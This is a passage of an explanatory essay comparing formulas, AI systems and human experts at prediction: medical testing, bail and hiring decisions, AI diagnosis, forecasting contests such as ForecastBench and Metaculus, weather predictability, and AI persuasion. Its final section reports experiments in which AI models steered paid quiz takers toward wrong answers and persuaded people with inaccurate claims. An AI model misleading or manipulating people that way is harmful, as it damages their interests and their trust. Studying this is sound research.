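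The doctors tested many patients who had little chance of benefiting. Testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life gained, which looks acceptable by American standards. But this figure varied widely between patients, and 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

The doctors also failed to test many patients at high risk. In the month after their visit, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which medical guidelines recommend testing, and about a third of those events led to death. Many had not even had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and harmless recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors who recognised the risk but decided against surgery for a frail patient would probably still have ordered an ECG.

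Comparing shifts of staff provided a further check, because some shifts test much more than others and patients do not choose which one they get. Arriving during a shift that tested more made no clear difference to the average patient's health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a relative reduction of 32%.

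Being paid per test could explain why doctors test too much, but not why they also miss high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudge risk. The doctors give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and appear to use too simple a model of risk.

The amount of data probably explains why that last finding seems to contradict Dawes, whose simple formulas beat people. A complicated formula based on only 111 students mostly fits accidents of the sample. A model trained on a quarter of a million visits can learn which unusual combinations of facts really are dangerous, which a doctor cannot learn from a few thousand patients.

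### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

This doesn't mean that formulas predict people's lives accurately. The largest test was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The organisers gave researchers almost 13,000 variables from the child's first nine years and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

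Each of 160 teams received the outcomes for half of the families and submitted predictions for the other half. The organisers scored the predictions by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for a perfect prediction. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well.

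Some of this failure is due to the small sample, since about 2,000 families is not many for a model learning from 13,000 variables. But even a larger dataset would not have included everything that happened to these children between the ages of nine and 15. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), that outcomes like these would stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

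Predictions of reoffending seem to have a low ceiling too. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, and American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. Dressel and Farid paid people on the internet to read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Florida and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. The majority answer was right for 67% of defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as either.

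Unlike judges, however, these untrained people were told after every answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. But formulas did better than people in the three other datasets they tried, and the difference was largest when people received no feedback. Formulas also did better when both sides had more facts to work with. The tie in Florida therefore came partly from the task being unusually easy for people, who had a few relevant facts and constant feedback.

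Psychiatrists have tried for decades to identify the patients most likely to die by suicide. In *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, Large found that the odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in groups rated high-risk as in the others, and that these assessments had not improved over time. If 1% of lower-risk patients die by suicide, this ratio implies that only about 4.7% of high-risk patients do.

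### Two gaps

Experts can thus be well below the best formula while the best formula is still far from certainty, and the hiring figures allow a comparison of the two distances. Suppose an employer hires the most promising 30% of applicants, and both predictions and performance follow a bell curve. The average hire will then be 1.16 × *r* standard deviations better than the average applicant, where *r* is the correlation between prediction and performance:

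- with the expert's correlation of 0.28, the average hire is 0.32 standard deviations better;
- with the formula's 0.44, 0.51 standard deviations better;
- with perfect foresight, 1.16 standard deviations better.

Replacing the expert with the formula increases the employer's gain by more than half, but closes less than a quarter of the gap between the expert and perfect prediction. Part of the remaining gap exists because supervisors' ratings of performance contain random errors, which no method could predict. If 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in performance, the formula's correlation with true performance is 0.44/√0.6, or about 0.57.

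Similarly, in bail decisions, the judges jailed about 26% of defendants, and about 11% of all defendants were released and then missed court. A judge who knew in advance who would miss court could probably have prevented every failure to appear while jailing fewer defendants. Kleinberg's model could prevent about a quarter of those failures.

The ceiling on accuracy lies somewhere between the formula's accuracy and perfect prediction, depending on how much of the error is irreducible. A more intelligent reader of the same file could beat a formula that misses a useful pattern. But when 160 teams try every method they know and barely beat a four-variable model, there are probably few useful patterns left to find in that file.

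### Private information, broken legs and other goals

Experts often know things that the records leave out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found evidence of this in ECG recordings, which their main model did not use but which they could obtain for some patients. Adding the recordings lowered the predicted risk for every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, so the doctors had evidently seen something reassuring. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore did not rely on the model's predictions to prove a mistake. They looked instead at what happened to the untested patients, and found that many soon had serious heart problems anyway.

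In the hiring studies, too, experts did worse than the formulas even when they had extra information. Private information gives an expert an advantage over a formula only if it adds more accuracy than the expert loses by combining all the information inconsistently.

Meehl himself raised a different objection. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula. Nobody has enough data on professors with broken legs to account for them in the formula, but a human spots the problem at once.

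Experts allowed to overrule a formula could in principle do so only when they know a decisive fact it omits, such as that a person it expects to go to the cinema has just broken a leg. In practice, they see such exceptions too often. If they overruled formulas only when they had a decisive fact, the term for extra insight in the judgment model would be clearly positive, and it hardly ever is. A broken leg is also unusually clear, because anyone can see it and everyone agrees about what it means for a trip to the cinema. When an interviewer feels that a candidate lacks drive, others may not see it or agree about what it means for the job.

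A more serious objection is that the formula may predict the wrong thing. A judge may care more about violence than missed court dates, or may care about a defendant's children or about treating racial groups alike. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these goals and found that their model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. This answers the objection for goals that someone has measured, but not for unmeasured ones, such as keeping a mother with children who need her. A judge who releases her for that reason hasn't made an error of prediction.

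Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result depends on how researchers set up the comparison. The possible outcomes must be few, the facts must be machine-readable, and the score must be an average over many cases. Under those conditions, statistical theory leads us to expect the formula to win, because it is fitted to past averages and judged on its average performance. The decades of studies in which formulas won are therefore good evidence about routine decisions of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how formulas would compare with a doctor who has to diagnose a patient from an open-ended list of possible diseases.

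### AI diagnosis

Language models can now read a doctor's notes, ask questions and suggest any diagnosis in the medical literature, so nobody has to turn the facts into numbers first.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started each case with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before settling on a diagnosis. It was right in 80% of cases and spent about $2,400 per case. Twenty-one practising doctors who worked on a subset of the cases were right 20% of the time and spent almost $3,000 per case.

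This experiment bears on Dawes's view that experts' real skill is knowing what to look for, because the system chose its own questions and still did better than the doctors. But the doctors were generalists facing rare diseases, and they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, so their 20% is far from the best that people could do. The journal also picks cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so the irreducible error is much smaller than in ordinary practice.

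Doctors who use an AI sometimes do worse than the AI alone. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google asked 20 doctors to list up to ten diagnoses for 302 cases from the same journal. The correct diagnosis was on the list in about 34% of cases when the doctors worked unaided, 44% when they could search the internet and 52% when they could also consult Google's model. The model's own lists included it in 59%. The doctors presumably rejected some correct suggestions, much as experts who overrule a formula often make its predictions worse.

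Doctors working with a model did better on treatment decisions, which have less clear answers. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through such decisions with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

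All of these tests used written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, studied 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 clinics in Nairobi. For some clinicians, an OpenAI model checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. According to doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records, these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Their patients were not clearly more likely to feel better afterwards, perhaps because most people who visit such clinics recover anyway.

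The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, tested an image-reading program rather than a language model in breast cancer screening. It assigned more than 105,000 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The program sent most X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

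Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have become dangerous, so the organisers also counted the cancers that appeared between one screening and the next. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could easily produce that difference of about 11 women. Of all the cancers found at a screening or before the next one, the usual method caught about 74% and the AI-supported method about 80%. Nobody knows how many of the rest were visible on the X-rays, since some probably grew only afterwards.

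## Forecasting world events and the weather

The formulas that beat judges and recruiters were derived from thousands of similar cases. A forecaster who is asked whether a ceasefire will hold until June can draw only on a few loosely similar conflicts and this week's news. Narayanan and Kapoor made one of their two predictions about this kind of forecasting, so it tests their argument more directly than chess or hiring does.

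They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. A tie would fit the prediction, and so would an AI's narrow win over people working alone. To refute it, an AI would have to beat a team of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions that nobody could yet answer, by a margin too large to be luck and large enough to matter to someone using the forecasts.

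Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a margin is meaningful, and it is unclear what counts as a simple tool. The forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If a language model counts as a simple tool, the human team can have almost everything the machine has, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction becomes very hard to refute.

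### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest for AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

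The scoring starts from the Brier score, with an adjustment because some questions are harder than others. For a market question, the organisers subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. They then convert the average into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market error))

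*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the figures for August 2026, when the average market error was 0.0769. Adding the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gives 0.0596, and 100 × (1 − √0.0596) is about 75.6. The same calculation gives about 76.6 for a system from the company Cassi AI, which had an adjusted score of −0.0220. The overall ranking gives the market and dataset halves equal weight.

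The benchmark's human scores come from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answer different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters relies entirely on the adjustment for difficulty.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi, uses language models to break a question into parts, search for recent news and make separate forecasts, which another model then combines. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

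"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would often produce a gap that large by luck. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. With so few human forecasts, the comparison could easily miss a real difference in either direction. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit a win for AI.

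Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares steadily improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It says that discussion and updating are essential to superforecasting, and that randomised trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. It also doubts that the market questions differ much from the dataset ones. For example, one market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends on temperature data.

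Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection about teams is strong here, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The age of the human forecasts matters less than it may seem, because nobody has suggested that superforecasters improved much between 2024 and 2026, except by using AI. The more serious problem is that people and machines never answered the same questions.

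Changes in the published index can also mislead. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average market error, which rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. Comparing an AI's August score with the human score from April would therefore have shown a false gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-November, Scott Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

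### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests that avoid most of these problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions. For the contest of January to April 2026, Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. The opposing team consisted of the ten bots that scored best on a separate set of questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

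On such a question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave it)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it does not happen, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
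|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was far too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.00001 in Metaculus's analysis). The score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1% (p = 0.247). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row of the table follows from those two figures.

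Good Judgment said in July that professionals led the bots on Metaculus "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the professionals lost nearly all of their lead in the next two contests.

Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In summer only four did, though professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining bots helped only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

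These contests come close to testing the prediction because they included a trained team that could discuss each question. But the questions ranged from politics to Tesla's deliveries, and all resolved within a few months. An AI could take a clear lead by forecasting economic statistics better, even if it were no better at forecasting elections.

A small lead would also take years to confirm. The spring contest had 99 shared questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points. At that level of noise, it would take about 1,300 questions to have an even chance of finding a true one-point lead statistically significant. That is 13 contests, or more than four years at three contests a year.

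Metaculus also holds an open tournament each season, the Metaculus Cup, with about 50 questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading, the human forecaster benshindel was second, and bots held five of the top ten places. A bot won the summer cup, the first time one had won the tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

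A win over 50 questions depends heavily on luck. Only four of the top ten from spring, two people and two bots, were still in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. The win is therefore weaker evidence than the team contests, although both point to a rough tie.

### Nobody clearly beat the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus asked whether the entrants' forecasts improve on that price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

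The correction matters because some entries can look good by luck. A forecaster exactly as accurate as the market has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better in an ordinary test. Before the correction, 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would still appear to have one. Two did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

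Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, before anyone knew how they would score. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it already ranked so high on market questions, and that selection still makes its p-value lower than it should be.

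On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, even though the price they had seen was ten days older than the one used for scoring. Over the whole pool, the older prices have a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer ones 0.077, so the market became more accurate in those ten days.

The price cannot be the ceiling if people can beat it. The evidence that they can is thin, because it comes from only 57 questions, but the other results also suggest that the price is just a strong baseline. When the benchmark's organisers ran their own models without the price, the models scored 51.5 on the index, barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models made a good number worse by adjusting it, as did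 the experts who overruled a formula, so their failure is little evidence of what a better forecaster could do.

Many of the questions also leave almost no room to improve on the market. Half of the market prices are within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the market gives 5% to an event whose true probability is 3%, a perfect forecaster lowers the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, where there is more room for error.

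Some systems may do little more than follow the market. The predictions of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s.

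A single forecast shows very little about whether a forecaster is better or just bolder, and it takes many forecasts to tell. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 100% beats one who said 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, but if it doesn't, the first forecaster does worse by about 0.15.

A larger set of results has a similar weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

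The superforecasters and the market favoured different candidates only in Iowa. The Democrat won there, after the superforecasters had put the chance of that at 52% and the market at 43%. That race accounts for about two fifths of the 0.015 gap. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market in the Democrats who won in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the four races together explain most of the gap. Races in the same year tend to move together, so these four successes may largely reflect one correct judgment about the national mood.

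Neither contest shows how much forecasting error is irreducible. Working that out for a Brier score of 0.083 would require the true probabilities, which can't be estimated from the result of an election that happens only once. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. His finding describes the people he studied and does not prove that nobody could predict further ahead.

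### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Meteorologists are better placed to estimate the limit, because they have equations for the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz used equations to estimate it in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). An unnoticed gust changes how a cloud develops, the cloud changes a thunderstorm, and the thunderstorm eventually changes the path of a weather system a thousand kilometres across. Each improvement in the precision of measurements delays this by less than the last, because small motions change faster than large ones.

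In the standard theory of turbulence, a motion half the size changes in about 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems of half the largest size to the largest ones. Tracing it back through ever smaller motions gives a total of

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Once someone had measured every motion down to a thousandth of the largest size, measuring everything smaller would extend the forecast by only about three hours. This result depends on how quickly errors grow at small scales. If errors always took five days to spread to motions twice as large, each halving of the smallest size measured would add another five days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead one could predict.

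Lorenz estimated that individual clouds are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested how far ahead weather can be predicted, using modern physics-based models. They ran the same forecast from almost identical starting conditions and tracked how the results diverged. At the time, useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about ten days ahead. Cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend that range by up to five days, which puts the limit at roughly two weeks.

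This limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can partly predict the average weather over a season, because slow changes in the oceans make warm or wet months more likely.

For decades, the reach of physics-based forecasts grew by about one day every ten years. AI models have recently sped up progress in forecasting. They learn from decades of past weather and predict the next state of the atmosphere without solving the equations of physics. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their model, GraphCast, with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For forecasts up to ten days ahead, GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures.

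A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so weather centres also run many forecasts from slightly different starting points. Ilan Price and colleagues tested an AI model that does this, GenCast, in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024). For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, it beat the European centre's set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. Later that year, Google DeepMind reported that its five-day forecasts of the paths of tropical cyclones were as accurate as the centre's physics-based forecasts at three and a half days.

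A gain of a day and a half is large for the field, but it is consistent with a two-week limit. AI models also still depend on physics-based systems to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the current atmosphere, and better reasoning cannot replace missing measurements.

The limit may be further away than Lorenz thought. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for small changes to GraphCast's starting conditions that would give the best forecasts throughout 2020. With these changes, the average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and for more than 30 days the forecasts remained better than a guess based on the usual climate.

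Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the best starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The forecasts show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting point close to the measured one. But the starting conditions helped partly by compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different AI model, the reduction in error peaked at 21% after four days.

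AI models may also be unsuited to measuring this limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether tiny errors grow in an AI model as they do in a physics-based one. The errors grew far too slowly. Because fast error growth causes the limit, a model that lacks it could appear to show that there is no limit. Two weeks remains the better-supported estimate, though it is less secure than it was.

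Human skill was never near the ceiling in weather forecasting. Before computers, forecasters drew maps by hand and could predict little beyond a day or two. Computers have since extended useful forecasts most of the way to the estimated limit. The high irreducible error two weeks ahead did not imply that human forecasts for several days ahead were already the best possible.

### Scott Alexander's test

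World events have no equations from which to calculate such a limit, so we can only watch what happens as machines improve, as Alexander proposed in July 2026. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If AI far surpasses the best people, Alexander thinks that would be a reason to worry that it will do the same in other skills. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two.

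The Metaculus scores cannot yet distinguish the two outcomes. Bots gained almost 19 points against professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one more point by the summer. The p-value for that last change was 0.784, which implies a margin of error of about seven points, so the apparent levelling off may be noise. Alexander cites an improvement of 0.9 points a month, on a different Metaculus scale. Four months at that rate would add 3.6 points, which is within the summer result's margin of error.

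Even a lasting plateau would have more than one possible explanation. Systems that read the same news and rely on the same market prices could all level off near the market's accuracy, whether or not better forecasts were possible. If the bots instead pull slightly ahead and then stop improving, people were not quite at the ceiling, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that there was little room for improvement.

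De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages that people can. He expects other faults, such as overconfidence, to be harder to fix, but points out that human forecasters have them too. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks judgment matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board.

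More thorough research of this kind can take forecasts past the human level without better reasoning. The best forecast depends on the information available, and some documents are available only in principle because no human forecaster has time to read them.

Cheaper forecasts would also be valuable even if they were no more accurate. Alexander used FutureSearch's system to estimate the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It processed hundreds of sources and gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on the wording. Hiring a team of superforecasters to answer such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so almost nobody would do it.

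By November, Alexander had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He wanted to know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Those answers would be more useful to someone making a decision, but they are harder to check because only one candidate wins and nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

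## Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who may use simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, the limit on persuasion comes mostly from the listener. Someone with good reasons to keep their savings would then turn down a brilliant persuader about as often as a competent one.

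Most experiments test something easier. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat for a few minutes with a person or an AI, and rate it again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of people who chatted about something unrelated. Participants lose nothing by changing their answer. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also discount tests with small costs, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

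Testing the prediction requires skilled human persuaders and an action that actually harms the person who takes it. No single experiment has both, because it would be unethical for researchers to try to persuade volunteers to do something like give away their savings.

### Contests with ordinary people

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. If a human debater would succeed half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 65% of the time. Without the personal information, the odds were only 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

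In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

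Following bad advice cost the quiz takers money, so this was a small case of persuading people to act against their own interest. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because the quiz takers stopped believing it when it argued for wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than human persuaders at misleading quiz takers but had no clear advantage overall.

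Campaign advertising is a harder standard, because professionals make it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In one, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants as much as a three-minute video of a teacher did, immediately and five weeks later. In the other, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of a minute or less.

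### Debaters and canvassers

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than professionals in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with that of several groups of people. The conversations were about British policy and typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
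|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and length | – | About 10 |
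| AI | – | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. None of the 275 people in these contests was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

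The skilled groups all scored between 7 and 10 points, and individuals within each group differed little. As with baseball teams, the similar results showed only that the people were similar to one another. Before the AI took part, these scores could have been mistaken for the most that anyone can achieve in such a conversation.

The AI's advantage came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, so its arguments seem to have been no better than theirs at similar length.

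Speed therefore mattered more here than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The experiment did not let anyone paste text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers might have done better if they could have pasted answers from a prepared file. A canvasser who pasted in a language model's replies could presumably match the AI, but then the model would be doing the persuading.

The contests also involved strangers exchanging text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better face to face, or with listeners who already know and trust them.

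### Bigger models, more facts and personal tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, gives the best evidence on whether persuasion levels off. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 issues. Across the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. At that rate, another eight points would take about 100,000 times as much training compute.

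Model size mattered less than the training developers do after pretraining. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Among the commercial models, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring its arguments to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. This small gain is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of personal information in the GPT-4 debates, but that experiment had only 150 debates per condition, so its estimate was very uncertain.

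More facts probably bring diminishing returns too. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the difference was worth about four points. If every tripling adds four points, the next four would require about 114 claims. At the AI's usual density, that is roughly 5,400 words, more than most people can read in 14 minutes. This is a crude extrapolation from two results, but it suggests that people's reading speed could limit persuasion no matter how intelligent the persuader is.

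Current models seem to persuade people mostly by making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. A more intelligent persuader might instead find the one fact that would change a particular person's mind.

Most of the effect also fades. In the study of 19 models, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among listeners from the later contests who were contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

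### Petitions, donations and purchases

People who change their opinion may still not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

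The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. This is a reason not to treat the opinion experiments as a measure of power over behaviour. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting them to act on their own views.

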